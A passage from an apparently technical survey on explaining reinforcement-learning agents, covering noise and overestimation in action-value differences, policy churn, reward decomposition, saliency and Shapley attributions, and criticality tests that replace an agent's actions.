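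A fixed threshold makes the problem worse. If s is 0.1, a threshold of 0.364 on the best-minus-worst difference would mark about one in twenty of these unimportant states as critical in the four-action environment, but nearly half of them in the 18-action one.

The number of actions can vary even within one game. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes one Atari agent that had only the actions each game needs (3 to 18) and another that had all 18 in every game. Extra actions that do nothing don't make a decision more important, but each adds another noisy value estimate, which makes an extreme estimate more likely.

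These figures shrink when the actions share some of their error. If the errors of every pair of actions have a correlation of 0.9, the best-minus-worst figure for four actions falls from 2.06s to 0.65s. The 18-action figure shrinks by the same factor, so it is still 77% larger. Subtracting the expected noise from each measurement would require knowing s, which may differ from state to state. Large differences don't need this correction. Errors of 0.1 could easily produce a gap of 0.04, but not the 1.70 difference between "up" and "down" in the Pong rally.

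### Overestimation from taking a maximum

The same noise gets into the training targets, because the DQN rule uses the highest estimated value in the next state. If several actions are equally good, the highest estimate is likely to be one that is too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* credits Thrun and Schwartz (1993) with the first analysis of this bias. If the errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the highest of m independent errors averages ε(m − 1)/(m + 1). After discounting, a target can therefore be too high on average by as much as

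γε(m − 1)/(m + 1)

If the errors in the learned values are independent and uniform between −ε and ε, and all n actions in the next state have the same true value, Q-learning's target is too high by γε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, where γ is the discount factor. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this overestimate is 0.059 for four actions and 0.089 for 18. In 2010, van Hasselt argued that random events in the environment can cause the same bias, even when the agent stores a separate value for every state and action.

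*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* proves that errors from any source can make the highest estimated action value too high. Suppose m actions have the same true value, the errors in their estimates add up to zero, and the mean squared error is C. The highest estimate is then at least √(C/(m − 1)) too high, whether or not the errors are independent. With four actions and C = 0.01, the smallest possible overestimate is 0.058. In that case, the estimates for three actions are 0.058 too high and the estimate for the fourth is 0.173 too low, which creates a false difference of 0.23 between the fourth action and the others.

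The paper illustrates this with ten actions that have identical true values in every state. It fits a curve to exact values for each action, but leaves out two neighbouring sample points, at a different place for each action. Even without noise, the ten curves differ, and their maximum is above the true value in almost every state. A more flexible curve matches all the samples but has larger errors between them.

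Overestimation also distorts the differences because actions lead to different states, and some states have noisier estimates than others. Suppose "left" and "right" are truly worth the same, and each leads to a state with four equally good actions. The errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.01 in the familiar state that "left" leads to, and 0.1 in the unfamiliar state that "right" leads to. If the errors are independent and normal and γ = 0.99, the target for "left" is on average 0.01 too high and the target for "right" is 0.10 too high. Training would therefore push the estimated value of "right" about 0.09 above that of "left", although the only errors are in the estimates for the next states.

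DQN substantially overestimated action values on Atari. In six games, the paper compared DQN's average estimate for the highest-valued action with the discounted rewards the trained agents actually collected, and the estimates were consistently higher. In two games, the overestimates became extreme and scores dropped as they set in, so the errors had apparently changed which actions ranked highest.

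### Actions the agent rarely tries

A value difference compares the action an agent usually takes with actions it may rarely take. Suppose an agent with 18 actions takes the greedy one 99% of the time and otherwise picks at random among all 18. It then takes each of the other actions on about one in 1,800 visits to a state. With so few trials, the network has to extrapolate the values of those actions from other states and actions.

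The agent's limited data on actions it rarely takes may also be out of date. Suppose an agent gets better at a later part of the game, so that every action in an earlier state is now worth 1 more. If it stores a separate value for each action, the estimated value of its usual action rises first. Until it tries the other actions again, that action's lead over them is up to 1 too large. A network that shares features between actions will also raise the other actions' values somewhat, but not necessarily by the right amounts.

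*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) analyses an especially clear case, which it calls a critic blind spot, in agents that can consult a hand-designed controller while they learn. In one method, IBRL, the critic estimates the value of the controller's action and of the agent's own proposal, and the agent takes whichever scores higher. Wherever the controller's action scores higher, the agent records only what happened after that action. The critic's value for the agent's own proposal, which the actor learns from, then depends on old data and extrapolation. More training does not help as long as the controller's action keeps scoring higher.

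The experiments are only indirect evidence of the effect, because they measured reward, not errors in the critic's values. On FourTank, a control task where the controller alone earns 98% as much as an agent trained without it, IBRL averaged 239.4 over 100 training runs, while soft actor-critic without the controller averaged 243.1. A one-sided test of the predicted shortfall gave p = 0.031. On GlassFurnace, where the controller earns 80% as much, IBRL did slightly better than plain soft actor-critic, and the same test gave p = 0.995. Berthelot and colleagues then restricted their prediction to controllers that earn at least about 90% as much. After further tests on FourTank, they also attributed most of the shortfall to another part of IBRL, which uses the controller's action in the training targets. The argument about missing data is convincing, but the measured effect is small and appeared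 in only one of the two tasks where they tested for it.

Missing data about the worst action is a particular problem for state importance, which is the best action's value minus the worst action's value. An agent that learns to avoid a very bad action stops collecting evidence about it.

### Greedy actions that keep changing

A single update may change even a well-trained network's greedy action, the one it ranks highest. Schaul and colleagues call this policy churn. They measured it in 15 Atari games by comparing each network with a copy one update older, using states from the agent's stored experience. One update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for Double DQN, a modified DQN, and in about 6% for R2D2, an agent with memory that plays many games in parallel. Each Double DQN update used only 32 recorded moves, so most of the changes were in states outside the training batch.

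Schaul and colleagues found that it takes about one update to change the greedy action in 10% of states. The median estimate from the more than 50 practitioners they asked was 1,000 updates. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states. This happened even in Pong, where the agent's play was arguably optimal.

Most of the swaps were between actions with different effects. Fixing the training data or replacing the estimated targets with actual rewards made little difference to churn. Churn fell sharply only when a linear model replaced the deep network. It also fell with advantage learning, which widens the gaps between action values, and it was lower in games and stages of training with larger gaps. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how value changes on states outside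 the batch change the policy, which then affects later value updates.

Churn may help an agent learn, because it makes the agent try different actions without deliberate randomness. Schaul and colleagues suggest that these are mostly actions whose values are already close to the best. The agent would then get more data about these actions but little about the ones it rates as terrible.

An explanation of why an agent chose "up" over "up and left" could therefore reverse after one update, even if the agent plays just as well as before. Schaul and colleagues measured only changes in the top action, so their figures do not show how much the larger differences fluctuate. Computing a difference at several late checkpoints would show whether its sign and size are stable.

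### How criticality changed during training

Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues tracked the variance of action values throughout training. In their cliff maze, an agent has to pass through a gap between two cliffs. It earns 10 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for entering a cliff. The gap is 0.3 units high and a step is 0.5 units long, so moving up or down inside it always ends in a cliff. They trained ten DQN agents for 2,000 episodes and saved each network every 100 episodes. Five agents reduced their random exploration on a fixed schedule. The other five reduced it only when their average reward reached a new best.

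Both groups reached similar scores at around episode 1,200. By then, the gap had faded from the maps of a fixed-schedule agent, where it had stood out early in training, but it was still visible in the maps of an adaptive agent. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues call the fading "unlearning". The true variance at the gap is still large, because for an agent that can reach the goal, moving along the gap is worth up to 10 and moving into a cliff is worth −1. However, the published maps show only one agent of each kind, on a normalised scale, so part of the fading may reflect a rise in variance elsewhere.

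The two groups passed through the gap about equally often, roughly 5,700 and 6,000 times, which suggests the number of visits was not the cause. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues propose that the adaptive agents had more useful variety in their experience. But the fixed-schedule agents kept trying "up" and "down" in the gap until about episode 750, while the adaptive agents mostly moved left and right. If trying the fatal moves were enough to remember them, the fixed-schedule agents should have been the ones that remembered. They might have forgotten the danger after they stopped trying those moves, but that wouldn't explain why the adaptive agents remembered it.

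A repeat of the comparison in a driving simulator used four hand-made traffic scenes. With the fixed schedule, the average variance rose until about episode 1,000 and then fell in all four scenes, although rewards kept improving. With the adaptive schedule, the variance stayed level or grew in three scenes but fell after episode 1,500 in the fourth.

The driving result is harder to interpret because nobody measured how much each choice mattered. As an agent learns to recover from a bad lane change, the true loss in return from making one under its own policy may fall. The variance could then shrink because the agent has improved. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues also warn that high variance may reflect uncertainty in the estimates. If so, some of the early rise would not reflect criticality.

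### Wider gaps in the wrong order

Some training methods are designed to keep small changes in an agent's input from changing its choice of action. *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2026) examines how these methods affect the values of the actions the agent does not choose. It compares a Double DQN agent with robustly trained agents on three Atari games. In a randomly chosen share of states, Korkmaz forced each agent to take either its second-ranked or its last-ranked action and measured the loss in score. The figures below average that loss as the share ranges from none of the states to all of them. A loss of 0 means no change, and 1 means the lowest possible score.

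| Game | Ordinary agent, second-best action | Ordinary agent, worst action | Robust agent, second-best action | Robust agent, worst action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.191 | 0.398 | 0.449 | 0.311 |
| RoadRunner | 0.247 | 0.393 | 0.414 | 0.345 |
| Freeway | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.351 | 0.241 |

If an agent's learned values rank its actions correctly, taking the action ranked worst should do more harm than taking the one ranked second best. This held for the ordinary agents, though on Freeway the difference was about as large as the measurement error. For the robust agents, the action ranked worst did less harm than the one ranked second best in all three games. Robust training also widened the action gaps and raised the value estimates, even though the robust agents scored about as well as the ordinary ones.

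This can happen because the training penalty is smaller when the best action stays far ahead of the runner-up under small changes to the input, while ranking the remaining actions correctly does not reduce it. Korkmaz proves that false values can have a smaller penalty than the true ones. In a case that fits the proof, three actions have true values of 1, 0.10 and 0.09. The third is the best action in another state, and its values in both states depend on the same parameters, so they rise together. Raising the best action's value in each state by 10% and lowering the runner-up's by 10% changes the three values to 1.10, 0.09 and 0.099. The action gap grows from 0.90 to 1.00, but the second and third actions swap places.

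Korkmaz's experiment shows that a wide gap between action values can coexist with a misleading ranking of the alternatives, which matters for any explanation that names a runner-up or a worst action. Korkmaz also concludes that robust training makes agents assign random values to the actions they reject, but averages over an episode cannot show that the values in each state are random. The losses also do not measure the value of a single deviation, because Korkmaz replaced actions many times in an episode.

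### Remedies and their limits

Double Q-learning reduces overestimation by using two sets of values. It chooses the best next action with one set and takes that action's value from the other, so an error that makes an action look best does not also inflate the target. Double DQN approximates this by using an older copy of the same network as the second set.

Double DQN evaluates actions with an older copy of the agent's network, which makes many of the same errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. Training two sets of action values that share hidden layers reduced overestimation in 42 of the games. Using two separate networks reduced it further but often caused underestimation. Giving each network its own stored experience as well substantially hurt performance. All these error measurements compare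 the values of actions the agent took with the rewards that followed. They don't test the values of the actions it rejected, so they can't show how accurate the differences are.

One could apply the same idea to a value difference by using one set of values to pick the best and worst actions and the other set to calculate the difference between them. In the example with equally good actions and independent noise, this difference averages zero instead of 2.06s or 3.64s. If the two sets share errors, some false importance remains.

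Another remedy separates the shared level from the differences. The dueling network of Wang and colleagues has one stream of layers for the state value and another for the advantages:

Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) − mean of A(s,·)

In a dueling network, the difference between two action values equals the difference between two outputs of the advantage stream, so errors in the value stream cancel exactly. In a maze of corridors with known action values, dueling and ordinary networks learned about equally fast with five actions. The dueling network was more accurate when there were 10 or 20 actions and all the extra actions did nothing.

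The formula must include the mean advantage because otherwise one could add any constant to V and subtract it from A without changing Q. Even with the mean, V is not exactly the state value under the agent's policy. The design also provides no evidence about untried actions, since training still adjusts the combined action values. R2D2 has a dueling network and still showed 6% churn.

*Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that shares the level across actions without a second stream. In the version that stores a separate value for each action, with four actions and the default setting, an update that would ordinarily raise the chosen action's value by 1 raises it by 7 and each of the others by 6. In the earlier case where every action became worth 1 more, the other actions would therefore get 6/7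 of the usual action's increase, and its false lead would be about 0.14 instead of 1. On Atari, the method increased DQN's action gaps and greatly reduced overestimation. But wider gaps are not necessarily more accurate, as Korkmaz's robust agents show.

One way to estimate the uncertainty in learned values is to train an ensemble of several networks and measure how far they disagree. For explanations, one should calculate the difference between actions within each network first and then look at its spread across networks. Suppose three networks value "up" at 9.5, 10.2 and 11.0, and "down" at 9.3, 10.0 and 10.8. The ranges for the two actions overlap almost completely, so separate intervals would hide the fact that "up" is 0.2 higher in every network. The method that Berthelot and colleagues propose for choosing between a controller and an agent uses a separate cautious estimate for each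 action, so it does not give an interval for the difference. Even when the networks in an ensemble agree, they can all be wrong, especially about an action that none of them has data on.

Distributional methods predict the range of possible rewards for each action as well as the average. For example, implicit quantile networks, which Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues also tested with their method, estimate the reward at any chosen percentile. This can reveal that two actions with equal averages carry different risks, but it doesn't show how uncertain the estimates of those averages are. If both actions lead to the same fair coin toss for 1 or −1, a perfect network predicts widely spread rewards for both, even though the difference between their averages is certain to be zero. Conversely, a network may predict a narrow range for an action the agent has never tried.

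Rollouts avoid the network's value estimates. If the rewards after each action have a standard deviation of σ, n independent rollouts per action give a measured difference with a standard error of σ√(2/n). In the Pong rally, where a point is worth 1 or −1, 50 rollouts per action give a standard error of at most 0.2, which is enough to confirm a difference of 1.70. A difference of 0.04 is much harder to confirm. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 5, reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes 125,000 rollouts per action. Using the same random events for both actions can reduce that number, because luck that affects both cancels in the difference.

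Rollouts require a simulator that can return to an exact state, so they cannot be run on a physical robot. Where rollouts are possible, the sample should include states with small estimated differences as well as large ones. Checking only the states that a network marks as critical can reveal false alarms, but not important states that the network misses, as it does in Pong.

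## Which rewards and which inputs a value difference comes from

Even an accurate value difference doesn't show why the agent prefers one action to another. Suppose a self-driving agent rates swerving around an obstacle 3 points above braking behind it. Those 3 points could come from avoiding a crash or from saving time, and the agent could be responding to the obstacle or to a shadow on the road. Reward decomposition separates the difference into one part for each kind of reward. Attribution changes parts of the agent's input and measures how the difference changes.

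### Splitting a difference by kind of reward

Many rewards are sums. A driving simulator might add up a crash penalty, a bonus for progress and a charge for fuel, and pass only the total to the agent. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, pass on the separate amounts and train the agent to estimate one action value for each. If Q_c(s,a) is the expected discounted reward of type c, then

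Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

and the difference between two actions splits the same way:

Q(s,a₁) − Q(s,a₂) = Σ Δ_c, with Δ_c = Q_c(s,a₁) − Q_c(s,a₂)

Swerving's 3-point lead over braking might be the sum of +6 for crash avoidance, +1 for progress and −4 for fuel.

The list becomes long when there are many types of reward, such as the more than ten used for an agent that played the video game Dota 2. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together, as part of what they call a minimal sufficient explanation. They find it by adding up the advantages, largest first, until the sum exceeds the total disadvantage. Here the disadvantages total 4 and crash avoidance is worth 6, so crash avoidance alone is enough. Swerving would still have the higher value, by 2 points, if it brought no progress.

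The explanation also lists the disadvantages that make every advantage in the set necessary. Suppose the advantages are 6 and 3 and the disadvantages are 7 and 1. The 6 alone cannot outweigh the total disadvantage of 8, so the set needs both advantages. The 7 alone outweighs the 6, which is enough to show that the 3 is necessary, so the explanation lists the 7 and leaves out the 1. In the swerving example, the only disadvantage to list is fuel.

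The explanation depends on how the designer divides the reward. If the designer split crash avoidance into "not hitting cars" and "staying on the road", at +3 each, the explanation would have to include both, even though the action values would stay the same.

Errors in the parts can also cancel in the total. Suppose the true parts were +2, +1 and 0, and the network overestimated both the crash advantage and the fuel cost by 4. The total of 3 and the choice would still be correct, but the explanation would include a fuel cost that does not exist.

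### Why every component needs the same policy

The components add up to the agent's action value only if they are all calculated for the same later behaviour. Suppose an agent faces two doors, with gold worth 10 behind one and treasure worth 15 behind the other. It can open a door, which ends the episode, or wait a step, and γ is 0.99. If the gold component is calculated as if the agent will open the gold door next, and the treasure component as if it will open the treasure door, the components for waiting add up to 9.9 + 14.85 = 24.75. Opening the treasure door is worth only 15, so the agent waits. The values are the same at the next step, so it waits forever.

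Waiting is worth 0 in gold and 14.85 in treasure under a single policy that opens the treasure door next, so the agent opens the door at once.

Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three training rules. Each moves a component towards r_c + γQ_c(s′,a′), and they differ only in the next action a′.

| Rule | Next action a′ | Policy that the values describe |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | The best action for that component alone | A different one for each component |
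| drSARSA | The action the agent takes while exploring | The exploring policy |
| drQ | The best action for the sum of all components | The agent's greedy policy |

HRA and drSARSA come from earlier work on learning rather than explanation. For drQ, Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that every component converges to its correct value under the optimal policy, provided the agent stores a separate value for each state-action pair and keeps trying every pair. Roughly, this is because the greedy action eventually stops changing, after which each component estimates the value of a fixed policy. The proof does not cover deep networks, and Schaul and colleagues found that their greedy actions keep changing even late in training.

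They tested neural-network versions of all three rules in Cliffworld, a maze small enough for them to calculate the exact values. The drQ and drSARSA agents found the best policy, and their component values were almost exactly right. The HRA agent failed in much the same way as the agent at the doors. In the cell just below the treasure, it pushed against a wall until the episode ended. Moving up would have collected the treasure and ended the episode, while the estimated value of every other move still included a gold reward that the agent never went on to collect.

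In an experiment with Lunar Lander, a game about landing a rocket, researchers split the reward into eight parts, four of them shaping rewards meant to guide learning. Near the landing pad, the minimal explanation for the agent's choice consisted of shaping rewards for speed and for distance from the pad. The rewards for landing and crashing had hardly any influence, though one might expect the agent to fire its main engine there to avoid a crash.

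That finding needs checking, because a component for potential-based shaping should show no difference between actions. Such shaping adds the same amount, −Φ(s), to the value of every action in a state. Either the shaping in this game was not potential-based, or the learned component values were wrong. Rollouts that record each type of reward separately could show which.

The split also exposed an error that a single total would probably have hidden. In the HRA agent, some components that could only subtract points had large positive values. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced these to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. It produced small positive values early in training, and the training targets then amplified them.

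Later work has kept the rule that all reward components use the same next action. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) applies it to robots that choose a point in an image to act on. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends decomposition to actor-critic agents and uses it to diagnose problems in their design. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), several other projects combine decomposition with other kinds of explanation, and some have tested the combinations on users.

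*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits an action value by when the reward arrives. In the earlier corridor, this would place all the value of stepping forward at the 50th move and all the value of stepping back at the 52nd. The two values therefore differ slightly because stepping back delays the reward by two moves, not because the reward is lost.

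### Tracing a difference to the input

Researchers also look for what in the agent's surroundings made one action better, which reward decomposition doesn't show. They change one feature of the state, such as a chess piece or a patch of the screen, and record how the agent's outputs change. A saliency map displays the results as highlights on the image. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) combines saliency maps with reward decomposition by drawing a separate map for each reward component.

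The map depends on which output one measures. Suppose a delivery robot values routes A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, and therefore takes A. Route A has a parcel, route C has a barrier, and the robot's full battery adds 5 to the value of every route. The table shows the effect of removing each feature.

| Feature removed | New values of A, B, C | Drop in A's value | Drop in A's lead over B | Drop in A's lead over C | SARFA score |
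|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full battery | −3, −4, −5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parcel on A | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Barrier on C | 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.48 |

The battery affects route A's value more than any other feature does, but it changes every route's value by the same amount, so the robot takes A with or without it. The barrier doesn't affect A's value, but without it the robot would take C.

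The last column comes from Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, who call their method SARFA. It first turns the action values into shares that add up to 1:

P(s,a) = e^Q(s,a) / Σ e^Q(s,b)

Adding the same amount to every action value leaves these shares unchanged. If â is the chosen action and s′ is the state without the feature, Δp = P(s,â) − P(s′,â) measures how much of its share the chosen action loses. The method then recalculates the shares among the other actions only, and measures how far they shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The score is

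S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp), with K = 1/(1 + D)

It is high only if removing the feature hurts the chosen action and leaves the balance among the others largely alone.

In one of the SARFA paper's chess positions, the engine Stockfish moves a bishop to b6 to trap a rook and the enemy queen. White's queen has no part in the trap, but removing it lowers the value of every move. Two earlier methods therefore highlight White's queen, because they measure changes in values or in the whole policy, while SARFA does not. SARFA also gives little weight to a black pawn on c6, because removing it raises the value of another move, bishop to b4, without affecting the value of the move to b6.

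However, that pawn is part of the reason the engine preferred b6 to b4. It plays the same role as the barrier on route C, and a direct measurement of the difference between the two moves would include the pawn.

SARFA scores also depend on the scale of the rewards. If all the values in the robot example were ten times larger, the robot would behave the same way, but the parcel's score would rise from 0.62 to 1.00 and the barrier's would fall from 0.48 to 0.17.

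Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players of roughly club strength. The players solved 72% of the puzzles with SARFA maps, 57% with no map, and 41% and 25% with maps from the two earlier methods. On another 100 puzzles, three experts marked the pieces that mattered for the correct move, and SARFA ranked a marked piece above an unmarked one about 92% of the time. These are good results for a hint system, but Puri and colleagues tested only how well the maps match people's reasoning, which may differ from the engine's.

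Puri and colleagues also list the method's limitations. It works by removing pieces, so it can't show that an empty square matters, and the removal may create an impossible position. It also tests one feature at a time. If either of two pieces is enough to guard a square, removing one leaves the square guarded, so both may score zero.

### Measuring the action or its value

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, offer two measures of how important a feature is. Each changes feature i by a small amount δ. The action-based measure records how far the chosen action moves:

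w_i = |a′ − a| / δ

The value-based measure records the change in the value of whatever action the agent chooses:

w_i = |Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)| / δ

The value-based measure has the same weakness as judging the robot by route A alone, as an example in the paper shows. The state has two features, S₁ and S₂, and the action a is a number from −1 to 1. The task lasts one step, with a reward of 100·S₂ + a·S₁. The best action is 1 when S₁ is positive and −1 when it is negative, so it does not depend on S₂. Yet when the best action is 1, a change in S₂ alters the value 100 times as much as the same change in S₁.

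The paper recommends the action-based measure as the default, but that measure can miss S₁ too. If S₁ is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the best action stays at 1, and both features score zero. The difference between the values of actions 1 and −1 avoids both problems. It equals 2·S₁, so in every state it changes with S₁ alone.

Both problems matter in the paper's Blackjack experiment. Changing the player's total by one point rarely changed the decision to draw or stop, so the action-based importance of the player's hand was zero at most steps. The value-based measure gave the hand a score throughout, which Wang, Meng and colleagues found more reasonable. But a better hand can raise the values of both drawing and stopping, and this measure doesn't separate that effect from an effect on the choice between them.

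Their main innovation is to let a change in one feature alter others, using a causal diagram that the researcher must supply or learn from data. In a simulated irrigation task, humidity gained importance because it also affects crop growth. In a braking task, the policy used only the distance to the goal, but the distance already travelled received the same peak importance, 0.502, because changing one changes the other. This score correctly reflects how the two distances are related, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which inputs the policy uses. In Lunar Lander, the results were close to those of an ordinary saliency map.

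### Sharing a difference among features

Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players, deal with features that back each other up. They average a feature's contribution over every order in which one could add the features. Let v(C) be the result when only the features in set C are known, and n the number of features. The contribution of feature i is

φ_i = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

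where the sum runs over every set C that leaves out i. Suppose an action leads by 4 points if the agent knows about either of two guards, or both, and by 0 if it knows about neither. Starting from full information, removing one guard changes nothing. The Shapley values are 2 each, which add up to the lead.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the formula to value differences by setting v(C) = Q_C(s,a*) − Q_C(s,a), where a* is the best action and Q_C comes from an agent that sees only the features in C. A variant uses the values of the states the actions lead to.

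One example used state values in a three-by-three grid where moving right is always best. From one corner, moving right led to a state with a value of 11.0, and moving up led to one with a value of 9.0. The method correctly attributed the whole 2-point difference to the column coordinate. Moving down was also worth 2 points less than moving right, but the method attributed 3.1 points of that difference to the column and −1.1 to the row. The row should not have mattered, because every state in the starting column has the same value.

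The likely cause is that Shi and colleagues train a separate agent for each set of features. Each agent's values reflect how it would act with only those features, so the calculation mixes different policies, much as HRA does. The method also requires training 2^n agents for n features, or 1,024 for ten.

The paper's results for Taxi, a game about delivering a passenger, contain a plainer inconsistency. When the passenger has arrived, the best action is to drop them off, and its lead over the average alternative can't be negative. With a baseline of zero, which the paper gives as the usual choice, the four contributions should add up to that lead, but the published values add up to −1.52. Either the calculation used a different baseline or some of the numbers are wrong. The paper still concludes from them that the destination was the crucial feature, because it alone had a positive contribution.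 It doesn't compare its attributions with any that are known to be correct.

Other work applies Shapley values to agents without taking differences between actions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) warns that applying them to a value function explains its predictions, not the agent's behaviour or performance. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) therefore defines separate calculations for behaviour and prediction. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models to estimate Shapley values instead of calculating them from every set of features.

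### Two maps of one driving agent

The dueling network already separates what all the actions share from what distinguishes them, so each part can have its own map. Wang and colleagues drew such maps for an agent that plays Enduro, a car-racing game. They calculated how strongly each stream's output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel:

value map = |∂V/∂pixel|, advantage map = |∂A(s,â)/∂pixel|

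The value map highlighted the score display and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map highlighted a car when it was directly in front, but showed very little when the road ahead was clear.

This fits the idea that cars on the horizon affect how much reward to expect, while a car just ahead affects what to do now. Like the robot's battery, the score display may help predict reward without favouring any action. However, the published evidence covers only two moments from one agent. The advantage map also follows a single output of the advantage stream, so it would highlight a pixel that raised every output equally, even though subtracting the mean would cancel that effect before it reached the action values. A map of the difference between two advantages would not have this problem.

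### Testing explanations drawn from maps

When a map highlights a car, it shows that the output is sensitive to those pixels. It doesn't show that the network recognises cars, that it would respond to a car in another lane, or that the value difference is accurate. Even if a difference of 0.04 is only noise, the map will attribute it to particular pixels.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers use saliency maps of game-playing agents. They found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 papers. Forty of these proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three came with further evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

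Atrey and colleagues then tested a well-known claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. Skilled agents often open a tunnel through the wall of bricks, and saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agents have learned to aim at it. If so, the maps should also highlight a tunnel elsewhere in the wall. Using a version of the game that let them rearrange its objects, they mirrored the bricks from left to right, but the highlight did not move with the tunnel. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, did not restore it.

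The agent may still have learned to use a tunnel in one familiar place, but the test rules out the general claim that it aims at tunnels wherever they are. The agent was an actor-critic, so its maps showed changes in action choice and expected reward, not in the differences between action values. But someone interpreting value differences could make the same mistake.

Atrey and colleagues recommend changing the game itself, because blurring or masking pixels can produce images the game would never show. They also recommend stating in advance which objects matter, what the agent has learned about them and what behaviour should follow. For the Enduro agent, one could claim that it recognises a car ahead and steers around it. To test this, one could move that car to different positions on the road and check whether the advantages of steering left and right swap when they should.

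## Tests that replace the agent's actions and measure the lost reward

To test whether one of an agent's decisions matters, researchers make it take a different action at that moment, let it continue as usual, and compare its reward with what it would have earned from its original choice. They don't change the scene, as they would when moving a car to another part of the road to test what the agent responds to.

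Replacing a single action measures the true value of something that a network only estimates. If an agent with policy π takes one random action in state s, it loses on average

Q^π(s,π(s)) − (1/|A|) Σ Q^π(s,a)

When the agent's own action is the best one, replacing it with a uniformly random action reduces expected reward by the best action value minus the mean, using true action values instead of learned ones. Replacing it with the second-best action reduces expected reward by the true action gap, and replacing it with the worst reduces it by the true state importance.

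A measure of criticality can give a high score to a moment where the choice makes little difference (a false positive) or a low score to a moment where a wrong action would greatly reduce the total reward (a false negative). The usual test replaces the actions at the N moments with the highest scores and records how far the total reward falls, so it can find only false positives.

Suppose an episode contains 20 decisions, and the agent loses a point for each one it gets wrong. One measure ranks all 20 at the top, while another ranks ten at the top and the other ten at the bottom, below hundreds of harmless moments. Replacing the actions at the ten top-ranked moments loses ten points under either measure, so both do equally well on the test. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, object to the test because it overlooks moments with low scores,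 when an agent may still be in imminent danger.

To find false negatives, researchers have either sampled single moments across the whole range of scores or replaced all the low-ranked actions at once and checked whether the agent still did well.

### True criticality

Sampling single moments requires a ground truth for each one. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define the true criticality of time step t as the expected drop in reward when random actions replace the agent's own for n steps:

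c(t,n;π) = E[R under π] − E[R under π′(t,n)]

R is the total discounted reward from step t onwards. The policy π′(t,n) picks uniformly random actions at steps t to t + n − 1 and is identical to π at all other steps. A random pick can coincide with the agent's own action, so with four actions, about a quarter of the "mistakes" are what the agent would have done anyway.

Larger values of n capture the harm from repeated mistakes, which a single replacement misses, as in the corridor. But an exact calculation would have to cover every possible sequence of n actions. With six actions and n = 32, there are about 8 × 10²⁴ of them. Grushin and colleagues therefore take a sample:

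1. Play up to step t and save the state of the game.
2. Let the agent continue for h steps, and add up its discounted rewards.
3. Return to the saved state, take n random actions, give control back to the agent, and add up the rewards over the same h steps. Repeat this with new random actions.
4. Subtract the average from step 3 from the total in step 2.

They set h so that γ^h is at most 0.01, which for γ = 0.99 means 459 steps. For each estimate, they run at least ten trials and continue until the 95% confidence interval extends no more than 0.2 either way. That is precise enough to detect a lost point in Pong, but not to distinguish a criticality of 0.1 from zero.

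The procedure works best in a deterministic game that can reload a saved state. In a game with random events, step 2 also needs repeated trials. In a deterministic game without saved states, one can replay the episode from the start each time. The procedure does not apply to a random game that cannot reload, and it is too slow to use while an agent is running.

Grushin and colleagues considered measuring the loss against optimal play instead of the agent's own policy. That would make criticality a property of the game alone, but finding an optimal policy can be intractable. They also decided against undiscounted rewards, because the agent learned to maximise discounted ones.

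### How well fast measures predict true criticality

Value differences are quick to compute, so they could substitute for true criticality if the two rise and fall together. Grushin and colleagues call any such fast measure a proxy. They tested proxies on Pong and Beamrider, a game in which the player pilots a ship and shoots at enemy ships. For each game, they trained two agents, APE-X and A3C. APE-X is based on DQN and estimates action values, so its proxy is state importance. A3C is an actor-critic agent, and its proxy is the highest log probability of any action minus the lowest. Both proxies adapt a measure from a 2017 paper by Lin and co-authors on attacking agents.

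Only the APE-X results test action values directly. The earlier formula that converts log probabilities into value differences assumes an optimal maximum-entropy agent, so the formula may not hold for the A3C agents.

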